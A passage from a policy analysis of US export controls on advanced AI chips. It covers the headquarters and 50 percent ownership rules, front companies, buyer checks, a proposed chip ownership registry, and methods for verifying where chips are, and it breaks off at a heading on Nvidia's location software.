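The headquarters test dates from November 17, 2023. It requires a license for buyers with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the buyers themselves are. The AI Diffusion Rule put this test in doubt, apparently by accident. In January 2025, BIS moved the test for the most powerful chips to another part of its regulations and made it part of the rule's new worldwide license requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, so sellers could not be sure whether the older headquarters test had gone too. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note that the Government Accountability Office's decision of May 12, 2026 on the announcement added to the confusion.

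The H200 rule had already given sellers strong reason to think they needed a license to sell to a buyer with a Chinese parent, even if the buyer was outside China. Its text in the Federal Register (2026) sets a presumption of denial for these buyers, and BIS would be unlikely to set one if no license were required.

On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the headquarters requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule and still applied. The promise not to enforce covered only chips for other buyers. On June 17, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covered servers and other products containing the chips. The May guidance also referred companies to the procedure for voluntarily reporting violations, which suggests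 that BIS did not consider the year of doubt an excuse.

Until BIS says otherwise, the guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators that otherwise comply with US rules to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips. Rosenbaum and Levitt point out that BIS did not define "bona fide" or say when further guidance might come. A Chinese-owned data center in Singapore might read "disposing" as permission to sell its old servers to anyone, but a sale to another Chinese-owned company would presumably still need a license.

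The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that BIS could enforce the headquarters requirement on a strict liability basis, without having to show that the seller was at fault. So a Malaysian dealer who asks sensible questions but believes a convincing lie may still have made an unlicensed sale. A careful check would probably help the dealer argue for a lower penalty, so sellers have good reason to do more than the general guidance demands.

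The test's wording also leaves a gap. It covers parent companies but not individual owners, so a company actually headquartered in Singapore could pass even if a businessperson in Shanghai personally owned it. The due diligence requirement in the November 2026 rule is broader because it covers ownership or control by "persons", but BIS introduced it for the controls on rented computing power.

### The 50 percent rule

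Putting a company on the Entity List does not by itself restrict its subsidiaries, so a blacklisted company can set up a new one and keep buying. On September 30, 2025, BIS published the Affiliates Rule to prevent this. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the rule automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed companies.

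Stakes held by different listed companies count together. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a buyer and another owns 25 percent, the total is 55 percent and the buyer needs the same licenses they do. An indirect stake can count for more than the listed company's economic share. Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 50 percent of the buyer. The listed company's economic share of the buyer is only 30 percent (0.6 × 0.5), but the rule restricts the holding company too, so its entire 50 percent counts and the buyer is also restricted.

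The Affiliates Rule also requires a seller that knows a buyer has a listed owner to determine the percentage that owner holds. Under the general guidance, a good explanation can resolve a seller's doubts, but it would not replace this figure. If the seller can't determine the percentage, it needs a license whenever a sale to the owner would need one, unless an exception applies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule on November 10, 2025, less than six weeks after publishing it, and expected to receive 245 fewer license applications over the following year as a result. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but on November 5 BIS filed a notice extending it through January 10, 2027. The rule will return after that date unless BIS extends the suspension again. The notice gives no reason for the extension, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing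 room* (2026) links it to the trade truce between the United States and China.

For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers many of the sales that the Affiliates Rule would, because a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license whether or not its parent is on the Entity List. The rule's suspension matters more for listed companies based elsewhere, such as Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company. If Megaspeed has no Chinese parent and sets up a wholly owned company in Japan, a chip sale to that company would need a license under the Affiliates Rule but would not automatically need one while the rule is suspended.

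A 50 percent threshold, even when in force, gives owners a reason to keep their stakes at 49 percent. It also doesn't cover influence through loans, family members or friendly managers, which a seller may discover only by looking closely at who runs the company.

### How front companies get through

A new company has no record to check. Tom's Hardware's *Sanctioned China firms creating front companies to acquire AI chips, says report* relays an earlier *New York Times* investigation of Sugon, a Chinese computer maker that the United States had cut off from Nvidia's chips because its customers included the Chinese military. Some former Sugon executives formed Nettrix, which within six months was one of China's largest makers of AI servers. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with Nettrix without breaking American law. A blacklist search for "Nettrix" would have found nothing, but checking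 where its executives had worked before would have led to Sugon.

Official reviewers can miss warning signs too, as a more recent case shows. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department approved New Matrix, a Chinese company, to assemble Nvidia's H200s into servers. When *The New York Times* checked the company's listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, it found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. New Matrix was not in the building's directory, and the park's property managers had no record of it. The investigation, published on November 7, also appeared in Turkey as Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, and in Singapore as The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026).

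New Matrix was only 17 months old, and Chinese corporate records connected its owners to a private equity fund that the United States blacklisted in 2024. The Taiwanese news report *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) names the fund as Wise Road. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for companies associated with the fund. 彭 notes that this is the analysts' inference, not a government finding. An empty registered office also does not prove that a company has no operations elsewhere.

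Still, New Matrix matched several items in BIS's guidance: a recent incorporation date, almost no online presence, a doubtful address and owners with troubling connections. A reseller that saw these would have had to ask for an explanation. The review may have produced one that is not public, but the Commerce Department may also have been in a hurry. In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. The report does not establish that anyone rushed the New Matrix application.

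The case is especially worrying because BIS relies partly on H200 purchasers to screen their own customers, and that screening offers little protection if the purchaser is itself a front.

Sellers can be stricter than the law requires. In July 2026, Nvidia removed more than half its Asian customers from an internal list of approved buyers, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. The cut probably removed some risky customers, but its size does not show how well Nvidia chose which customers to drop. Some of those companies may now turn to resellers, which often have fewer resources to check them.

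### Enhanced checks and independent audits

Avellar and Grunewald propose more thorough KYC checks in high-risk cases, which BIS would define using its red flags. Besides collecting documents, the seller or an accredited auditor would trace the people who ultimately own the buyer and check whether they have links to restricted companies. Commercial platforms such as WireScreen can automate much of this. The seller would then file a form with BIS confirming that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags.

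They describe the method as "established" and rate its effectiveness as medium, that is, it gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated buyer can evade it. A platform with old or incomplete records will miss a carefully hidden owner. They rate the effectiveness of simply comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business as low, because a moderately resourced adversary can defeat such checks alone, for instance by setting up a front company in a suitable industry. The ratings are based on their judgment, not on tests of how many front companies each method catches.

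The New Matrix case supports enhanced checks, because analysts found the connection to the blacklisted fund in corporate records and other Chinese-language information. A seller with the right database, or an employee who reads Chinese, might have found it too.

Running an enhanced check on every buyer catches more front companies than checking only suspicious cases, but it also flags more honest buyers. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30 of 1,000 buyers are fronts, and the check catches 80 percent of fronts but wrongly flags 10 percent of honest buyers. Checking everyone would catch 24 fronts and flag 97 honest companies, so about four out of five flagged buyers would be honest. If a quick first look narrowed the group to 200 buyers, including 25 of the fronts, the enhanced check would catch 20 fronts and flag only about 18 honest companies, but ten fronts would get through instead of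 six. Checking only high-risk cases seems sensible for older chips, while large orders of B200s probably justify checking every buyer.

Sellers also have an incentive not to check buyers too closely, which is why their checks would be audited. In Avellar and Grunewald's plan, sellers would submit a report from an accredited auditor or platform for each customer that bought more than a set number of chips in twelve months. Software at BIS would compare the reports with licenses and shipping records to find customers with no report, and officials would review the high-risk cases. Avellar and Grunewald rate such audits as "relatively established", because similar methods exist but would need some adaptation, and again rate their effectiveness as medium. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting the auditors.

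Audits would work better on American exporters than on resellers. If Dell ships servers to a new customer in Malaysia and files no KYC report, BIS can spot the omission in its export records. For sales within Malaysia, BIS would have to compare the audits with the license applications and reports that the November 2026 rule requires, and the software would not detect a seller who files nothing.

The auditor's independence also matters, because an auditor that sellers choose and pay may lose customers if it often finds problems. BIS could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself, or by rechecking a random sample of reports and withdrawing accreditation from careless auditors. An audit could cost little compared with the sale. At $15,000 a chip, the twenty servers in the Kuala Lumpur sale would be worth $2.4 million, so even a $10,000 report would add less than half a percent.

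Avellar and Grunewald stress that KYC checks can only screen buyers before a sale, not monitor them afterward. A Malaysian firm that passes every check in December could ship the servers to Shenzhen in March, and the file in Washington would still show a Malaysian owner and a data center with enough power to run them.

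## Recording who owns each chip

Suppose that in December 2026 BIS licenses the sale of the twenty used servers to the firm across town, and the firm quietly resells them three months later. In June an inspector finds the racks empty. The firm says it sold the servers to a company in Penang, which says it has since sold them as well. The inspector has no record to check either claim against.

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald wrote that a primary problem for enforcement was that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips should be, so it could not easily notice when they were somewhere else. They proposed a chip registry, a database that lists each chip's current owner and is updated whenever the chip changes hands. Vehicle registration works in much the same way. A police officer can look up a license plate and find out who is responsible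 for the car without tracing it back to the factory.

### What officials can look up today

BIS knows a fair amount about first sales. The electronic filing for a shipment from the United States lists the goods, quantity and recipient. A license file adds the intended use and whatever else the exporter had to declare. But each document describes a single transaction, and nobody has to update it when the chips are resold.

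Adding up the filings therefore gives the number of chips that have arrived, but doesn't subtract those that have left. Suppose a data center in Johor imports 1,000 H100s from the United States in 2024 and 500 more in 2025. It returns 40 faulty chips to the server builder's local office and receives 40 replacements from the United States. In early 2026 it sells 600 chips to another Malaysian company. The filings now add up to 1,540 chips, but the data center has only 900. An inspector who counts them cannot tell from the filings whether the other 640 went to a repair shop, another Malaysian company or Shenzhen.

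The total can also be too low, because it leaves out servers that came directly from Taiwan or from a local dealer. License files give only an upper limit, because they record the quantity approved, and few of the chips that BIS approved for China seem to have arrived.

The data center itself probably knows what it has, but as Avellar and Grunewald point out, the general record-keeping rules do not require it to keep an inventory log. BIS does require logs, and a report every six months, from data centers it has approved in advance as validated end users. These reports can show actual holdings, but changes can go unreported for up to six months, and a small cloud company that buys used servers is unlikely to have gone through the approval process.

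Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend the inventory requirement to other companies. This would cost little, since a well-run data center already tracks its equipment. But separate logs don't provide a continuous record of a chip's owners. If the company in Penang keeps no log, the chip can't be traced past that company.

### From the factory to the first resale

A registry entry would start when the manufacturer gives the chip an identifier. A printed serial number is the simplest kind, but it is easy to copy or move, as the Super Micro conspirators allegedly did. A registry can flag a copied number if two owners report it, but a registry alone would not have exposed the conspirators' dummy servers, because the real servers were in China, where nobody would have reported them.

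Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss building an identifier into the chip. One candidate is a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny accidental differences in manufacturing, which a forger cannot easily reproduce in another chip. They considered it an open question how to add an identifier cheaply without harming the chip. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) treat attestation, in which a chip proves its identity electronically, as an existing capability. It requires a working chip, so a dummy would fail an inspector's test.

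A manufacturer could also leave chips out of the registry. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips" and consider them unlikely, because building a factory that can make near-state-of-the-art chips is extremely difficult. An established factory could still underreport its output, but auditors could check whether its purchases of materials match its declared production.

Registering the first sale should be fairly easy. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, found that Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. The US government would therefore need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors.

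Later sales involve many small companies outside the United States. Convergence Analysis found precedents for making American companies report transfers of military technology, but none for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It expected allies to object to such a requirement as American overreach. The November 2026 rule has since created a partial precedent, because BIS will learn about some second owners in the five countries from the rule's license applications and sales reports. But BIS will receive neither document when a Malaysian company sells to an ordinary buyer in Japan.

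A registry should require the seller to report each transfer and the buyer to confirm receipt before the entry changes. If only the seller had to report, it could name a company that does not exist or has never heard of the deal. Requiring confirmation keeps the seller responsible until another company accepts the chips. A seller could still use its own front company, so someone would still have to check the buyer.

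### Moves, failures and disposal

US law does not count a company moving its own servers as a transfer, so a registry would need a separate rule to record such moves. CNAS proposed reports when chips are resold, destroyed or lost, which would keep the record of the owner current but not necessarily the address. That may be enough if officials only want to know whom to contact, but an inspector making an unannounced visit also needs the address.

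Chip failures would require regular updates to the registry. CNAS estimated that about 5 percent of Nvidia A100s in heavily used data centers fail each year, roughly five times the rate implied by the chip's specifications. At that rate, an owner of 512 chips would replace about 26 a year, and a registry of a million chips would have to record about 50,000 failures a year. Each replacement needs its own entry, and the faulty chip's entry should stay open while the chip is with a repair shop or manufacturer, because it may work again.

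Officials can compare reported failures with normal failure rates to help them spot owners who falsely report working chips as destroyed. This works better at a small site, where 150 write-offs among 512 chips would look strange, than at a large one. An owner of 100,000 chips might report 6,000 failures in a year instead of the expected 5,000, and nobody could be sure that anything was wrong. At $15,000 each, the extra 1,000 chips would be worth $15 million.

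An approved recycler could provide the verified disposal that Hendrycks and colleagues want by checking each chip's identifier, destroying the chip and confirming this to the registry. A dead chip's identifier cannot be read electronically, so the recycler would have to compare the chip's printed markings with the manufacturer's records or send the chip back to the manufacturer. The registry should keep the closed entry permanently, so that officials will know someone lied if the same identifier later turns up in a working server. Owners should also have to explain lost chips promptly, since otherwise they will report a loss to avoid the recycler.

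### One server and its three owners

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a database of serial numbers, ownership history, declared uses, transfers and locations. A registry for resale controls would also need to record each chip's model, because the license requirement depends on the chip's processing power, and the license or exclusion that allowed each transfer. It should also record who physically holds the chip, since a company may keep its servers in somebody else's building, and whether the chip is working, faulty, lost or destroyed.

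The table tracks one eight-chip server from the Kuala Lumpur sale, supposing that a registry had existed since 2024 and that today's license rules stay in force.

| Date | Event | Who reports it | What the registry then shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nvidia receives eight finished H100s | Nvidia | Eight identifiers, with Nvidia as owner |
| June 2024 | A server builder installs them and sells the server to the Kuala Lumpur company | Nvidia, the builder and the buyer | The server's number, its first user and an address |
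| December 2026 | The company sells the server to the firm across town | Seller and buyer | A second user and a US license number |
| August 2027 | One chip fails and the builder replaces it | The firm and the builder | Seven original chips and one new one; the builder holds the faulty chip |
| February 2029 | The firm sells the server to a company in Osaka | Seller and buyer | A third user, a Japanese address and a Malaysian permit number |
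| May 2032 | The Osaka company scraps the server | The company and the recycler | Eight closed entries |

If one of these chips turned up in Shenzhen in 2030, officials would know to start with the company in Osaka. Without the registry, the latest US record would probably be the December 2026 license, so they would start with a Malaysian firm that had lawfully sold the server. They would have to rely on its paperwork to find the next owner.

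### Who would run the registry

The early proposals were American and had a narrow purpose. ChinaTalk's *how to enforce the chip ban* proposed that sellers register controlled chips with BIS and notify it of secondhand sales. CNAS developed the idea further in 2023 and recommended a registry and random inspections in comments to BIS in February 2024 (CNAS 2024). Under the 2023 plan, BIS would collect the data through export licenses that it normally grants, as it already did for certain high-performance computers. CNAS thought a pilot could cost less than $1 million, mostly to set up the database, if BIS used some of its existing inspection staff.

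Sastry and colleagues saw uses for an international registry beyond stopping smuggling. It could help governments estimate how much computing power each company or country had, which many other AI rules would require them to know. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) takes up the idea as a first step toward an agreement under which countries would have to meet safety standards to buy advanced chips. The registry would begin with the United States and its allies, and would collect reports from at least Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. These six could account for a large share of new chips, but the list includes no distributor or reseller, so reports from these six alone would miss most of the sales that resale controls are meant to cover.

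| Proposal | Who would keep the registry | Which chips it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | BIS | Controlled chips exported from the United States, perhaps excluding purchases of eight or fewer |
| Sastry and colleagues | An international effort, with the keeper left open | New, cutting-edge chips for AI supercomputers |
| Convergence Analysis | BIS | High-end AI chips, from the time of manufacture |
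| Belfield | The United States and its allies | State-of-the-art AI chips, fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A new international body | All chips above a performance threshold, from the time of manufacture |

The international body that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would serve a much larger goal, which is to let governments halt the training of dangerously powerful AI systems. Their registry would therefore have to include chips in American data centers. An export registry could leave those out, but it would have no record of a server that a smuggler bought in Texas and shipped abroad. Registering chips when they are made would create that record.

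For resale controls, a registry at BIS seems the most realistic starting point. BIS already has legal authority over the chips, whereas an international body would need a treaty or something close to one. But BIS would need other governments' help to find owners who do not report, and those governments may see little reason to help the US list their own companies' equipment. Giving Malaysia access to the entries for chips on its territory would address its trade minister's complaint about not knowing who the importers are, and would give its officials a reason to correct mistakes.

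### Who answers for a missing chip

Belfield proposes a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for a chip at each stage. If the chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Officials would not have to start by showing what that company knew, as they generally must now to hold a seller liable for a later diversion.

This gives sellers a strong reason to report a resale, because the seller remains responsible until the registry lists someone else. It also gives smugglers a reason to find a buyer who does not mind being blamed. They could, for example, register the chips to a company with no assets and close it a month later. CNAS proposes letting officials investigate previous owners as well as the current one, which would make such a company less useful to smugglers. A fair rule might hold the last recorded owner responsible by default and require the previous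 owner to show that it had checked the buyer.

Some foreign resellers will not report. Convergence Analysis suggests cutting them off from American supply chains, including future chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest seizing unregistered chips at customs and restricting access to software updates. These threats will worry a dealer who wants to stay in business more than a company set up for a single shipment. Honest buyers could add some pressure if they could look up a used server's registered owner before paying and refuse to buy from anyone else.

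### Privacy and trade secrets

Sastry and colleagues ask how oppressive governments might misuse a registry and whether small owners could be exempt. Most of these chips sit in company data centers, so privacy is a limited concern, and governments already collect comparable records. In the United States, for example, businesses must report cash payments of more than $10,000.

Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A complete registry would show how much computing power each AI company had and how quickly it was adding more. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on companies' use of computing power would attract commercial and government spies, and that officials might later take jobs with competitors. A chip registry would carry the same risks. Buyers of used servers don't need to see this information, so the registry could tell them only whether the seller is the registered owner, and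 show the owner's other holdings, past purchases and locations only to authorized officials.

Exempting small purchases would protect some privacy and save paperwork, but CNAS's suggested limit of eight chips is the number in one standard H100 server. CNAS's condition was that small purchases remain a small part of the market, which they might not if smugglers could use the exemption. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argues that a registry would also help governments detect AI training spread over many small sites, because such training takes more chips in total, although older, unregistered chips would make the registry less effective. This is another reason to record small purchases, even if officials rarely inspect the buyers.

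### Chips sold before the registry began

CNAS estimated in 2023 that about a million controlled chips had been exported, and the total has grown since. Nvidia and the server builders could supply their old sales records as a starting point. Many of those records would name a distributor or a first owner that no longer has the chips, so BIS would have to treat them as leads for finding the current owners.

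The licensing system could help fill in the rest. BIS could require companies in the five countries to register older chips when they apply to sell them, and repair centers could register chips that come in for service. BIS could also set a date after which nobody could lawfully resell an unregistered chip, which would give owners a reason to register their chips while they still had resale value. BIS would have to make some allowance for honest owners with incomplete paperwork, especially those who bought used servers when no license was required. But if it automatically accepted every old chip, smugglers could obtain clean records for stolen or diverted ones, so BIS should check each claim against the manufacturer's sales records before creating an entry.

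## Verifying where the chips are

If a registry lists 2,000 H100s at a data center in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, someone still has to check whether the chips are there. Avellar and Grunewald describe six ways to check, and think governments could introduce all of them within about a year. The cheapest is reading shipping papers, and the most intrusive is sending inspectors into the server room.

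### Following the paperwork

In a document check, an auditor, the exporter's compliance staff or BIS picks chips at random and traces each one through its records. The reviewer first checks whether the parties, quantities and destinations agree across the license, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement. The reviewer then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading or air waybill that traveled with the goods, and the receiving warehouse's log. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that language models could do much of the reading on an online platform run by BIS.

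Checking documents costs little and doesn't require anyone to enter a data center. But owners can forge documents or hide behind other companies, so Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low. The documents also cover chips only up to delivery, so they are most useful as a list for inspectors.

### Visiting the data center

Before an inspection, the company submits its license, end-use statement, list of serial numbers, rack map and shipping logs. On site, inspectors choose a random sample of chips, check their serial numbers against the list, take photographs stamped with the time and place, and report any discrepancies.

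Avellar and Grunewald rate inspections as highly effective, but also as the most invasive method and one that takes a lot of staff time. BIS is short of staff and has outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave a gap, so they would reserve inspections mainly for high-risk exports.

The replica servers in the Super Micro case show that inspectors can be fooled if they only read labels. One defendant also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want companies to name their guides in advance, and inspectors to check the guides' credentials, look for tampered stickers and test that the equipment works. The strongest test is to verify a running chip's identity electronically. That takes longer, so inspectors could check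 serial numbers first and then confirm with the electronic test.

Even an inspector with poor records may notice that a building has too little room or power for the chips it should hold.

### Inspecting by video

An auditor can inspect a data center by video instead of traveling there. The data center can install fixed cameras that the auditor watches over a secure connection, or a staff member can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives directions. During a walkthrough, the auditor might ask to see inside a particular rack, or ask someone to hold up a code the auditor has just made up.

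Arms control inspectors have long used fixed cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating cases, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video check as medium, because an owner could stage the scene or substitute AI-generated video. They suggest giving each camera an electronic certificate and placing it in view of another camera, which would record any tampering.

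Avellar and Grunewald note that the IAEA relied heavily on inspecting facilities in a mechanical way, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. Cameras have a similar limit, because smuggled chips are in places where nobody has installed one. Video from Johor can show investigators that a rack is empty, but not where its servers went.

### Asking for a chip back

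BIS could also have owners send in randomly selected chips for inspection. It would draw serial numbers from the registry and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner would have to use an established courier, which would make it harder to send the chip from somewhere else unnoticed. Staff would verify the chip and send it back. If it arrived late, showed signs of tampering or never came, BIS would investigate or inspect the site.

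If the deadline is short, a chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request came. Meeting a 24-hour deadline is better evidence of this than meeting a 48-hour one, because a chip could be flown from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in only about four hours.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method highly effective and expect it to be a small burden, because data centers already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent of the chips a year. (CNAS's estimate of 5 percent failing each year, used in the registry calculations, is about ten times higher.) But the low replacement rate weakens their argument. At 0.45 percent, a site with 2,000 chips makes nine swaps a year, and sixty return requests would add almost seven times that number. The burden is small only if BIS spreads its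 requests over many sites or, as Avellar and Grunewald also suggest, lends owners spare chips while theirs are away.

The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a fake. BIS could limit the expense by starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### How many chips to check

Nobody can inspect or recall every chip, but a random sample can reveal a lot. If a share *d* of the chips is missing and officials check *n* chips at random, then

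probability of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

If a fraction *d* of the chips is missing, a random check has a probability of 1 − *d* of finding the chip present, and the probability that all *n* checks do is (1 − *d*)^*n*. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, officials need about 60 checks if 5 percent are missing and about 300 if 1 percent are. The table applies this to a site that should hold 100,000 chips.

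| Share missing | Chips missing | Random checks for about a 95 percent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 30,000 | 9 |
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 60 |
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | 3,000 |

Bulk diversion is easy to detect by sampling if officials have a reliable list of chips to sample from. At Megaspeed, about 50,000 of 136,000 processors, or 37 percent, were missing from the company's sites. Checking seven processors at random would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

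An owner who loses a small share of the chips at a very large site is much harder to catch. Officials would have to check 300 chips to be fairly sure of noticing the 1,000 missing in the third row. At ten minutes per check, that would take 50 hours, compared with ten hours for a sample of 60.

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of chips missing. The size of the site hardly matters unless the site is small. If five of an owner's 512 used H100s were missing, about 230 checks would be enough, because each chip that officials rule out leaves noticeably fewer to search.

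Small owners pose a different problem, because a random sample of chips can easily miss them. Suppose Malaysia has 200,000 registered chips and BIS draws 300 at random. The firm that bought the twenty servers owns 160 chips, and there is about a 21 percent chance that the sample includes any of them. If that firm had sold every chip to China, the sample would probably miss it. BIS should therefore sample owners as well as chips, and check at least one or two chips at each small company it picks.

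The formula also assumes that a check always detects a missing chip. If a good fake fools inspectors half the time and 5 percent of chips are missing, 60 checks have only a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip, and officials need nearly 120 checks to get back to 95 percent. If the same fake would fool the same inspector every time, more checks don't help, and officials need a better test.

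### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification can check far more chips than an inspector can visit. A landmark server, which is a computer at a known location, sends a chip a message over the internet. The chip proves its identity by replying with the help of a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond (a thousandth of a second). The signal travels both ways, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means the chip is within about 100*t* kilometers of the server. The table shows the fastest possible replies to a server in Johor, assuming the fiber is straight and the chip responds instantly.

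| Where the chip is | Approximate distance | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 20 km | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 290 km | 2.9 milliseconds |
| Bangkok | 1,400 km | 14 milliseconds |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 milliseconds |

A chip in Johor might reply in 2 milliseconds, which places it within 200 kilometers of the server that contacted it and rules out Shenzhen. A genuine reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables bend and equipment along the way adds delay.

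A slow reply is harder to interpret. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 kilometers, whether in Shenzhen or on the next street, because a busy network can also delay the reply from a nearby chip. But if a chip has replied in 2 milliseconds every week for a year and suddenly takes 30, that is reason for a phone call and perhaps a visit.

The time the chip takes to compute its answer also adds to the possible distance. Three extra milliseconds add 300 kilometers, unless engineers know the processing time and subtract it.

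For AI chips, this precision is usually enough to separate Malaysia from mainland China. It is less useful over short distances. Taipei is only about 250 kilometers from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would have to reply in under 2.5 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou. The method also can't reliably distinguish a server in Johor from one in Singapore, though a sale from one to the other may need a US license. If the Kuala Lumpur company sells its servers across town without permission, the reading barely changes. The method can detect chips that have left the region, but officials need the registry and the license file to find out who owns the chips.

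### Cost and blind spots

The chips already have the hardware for communicating, so Nvidia would only have to update their firmware, the built-in software that runs them, according to Avellar and Grunewald's *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* in AI Frontiers. The article puts the development cost at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Both figures come from IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by Brass and Aarne that set out the proposal. Spread over a million chips, the network would cost at most $12.50 a chip each year, less than a thousandth of the price of a used H100 in the earlier examples.

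That leaves out the cost of following up suspicious readings. If officials tested 100,000 chips a day and one correctly located chip in 10,000 gave a suspicious reading, they would get ten false alarms a day. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, is more cautious about the price in *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), which calls it "feasible but non-trivial".

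Engineers from other parts of the chip industry have given much less encouraging figures. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Erik Wood of the German chipmaker Infineon recalls a 2020 study of adding location tracking to a microcontroller, a small chip used in appliances and cars. The tracking would have raised the chip's price from $2 to $5, partly because the final programming had to take place in secure rooms. An extra $3 ruins the business case for a $2 chip but would hardly matter for an AI accelerator. The H100 also already has a secret key.

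The larger limitation is that a chip cannot respond to a location check until someone installs it and connects it to a network. A server that disappears from a warehouse in Penang, or on the way there, gives no reading. A deadline would help. If BIS required every exported chip to respond from its declared address within, say, 60 days of delivery, a missing response would be a reason to investigate.

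To track chips in transit, US authorities have secretly put location devices in selected shipments that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China, according to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*. These trackers suit investigations that have already identified a suspect, and can help build a criminal case, but they don't replace routine checks on everyone else.

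Owners can also falsify readings, and an attacker who took over a landmark server could corrupt its measurements. More landmark servers near high-risk places and a registry of where each chip should be make this harder, but some failures will remain. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that such hardware should be expected to show evidence of tampering, as in nuclear safeguards, rather than to make tampering impossible. This standard seems right for resale controls, since officials can send an inspector when a reading looks wrong. If they treated normal readings as proof and stopped visiting, they would be more likely to miss falsified ones.

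### How the methods compare

Avellar and Grunewald give the six methods these ratings.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
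| Random return requests | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location verification | Novel | High | Not invasive |

A "High" rating means that a method is difficult to evade for all the adversaries they consider, including well-resourced groups linked to a state. That rating looks generous for delay-based verification, since they acknowledge that there are ways to defeat it and that it can't locate chips before they are installed. Like their ratings of buyer checks, these ratings are judgments, not test results.

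CSET's ranking is partly different. Its researchers judged each method by how accurate and secure it is, whether officials can verify the result, and how easily they can repeat the check. They recommend delay-based checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and consider mail-in inspections and video less robust. They also warn that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention.

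Avellar and Grunewald also want to use delay-based checks as a first line of detection, so the main disagreement is over return requests. CSET makes a good point that delay-based checks are easier to repeat, since a server can test the same chip every day, while each return request takes a courier, an embassy employee and some of the owner's time. But a returned chip is physical evidence that doesn't depend on a network measurement, and a small owner with no permanent connection to a landmark server can still mail one in. Return requests could be a useful spot check on used servers at small companies, even if they never become the main system.

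CSET also recommends making a single body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and reporting when it is somewhere else, even after the chip is resold. If this duty passed to each new owner instead, an owner that illegally moved a chip would be responsible for reporting itself.

### Nvidia's own location software

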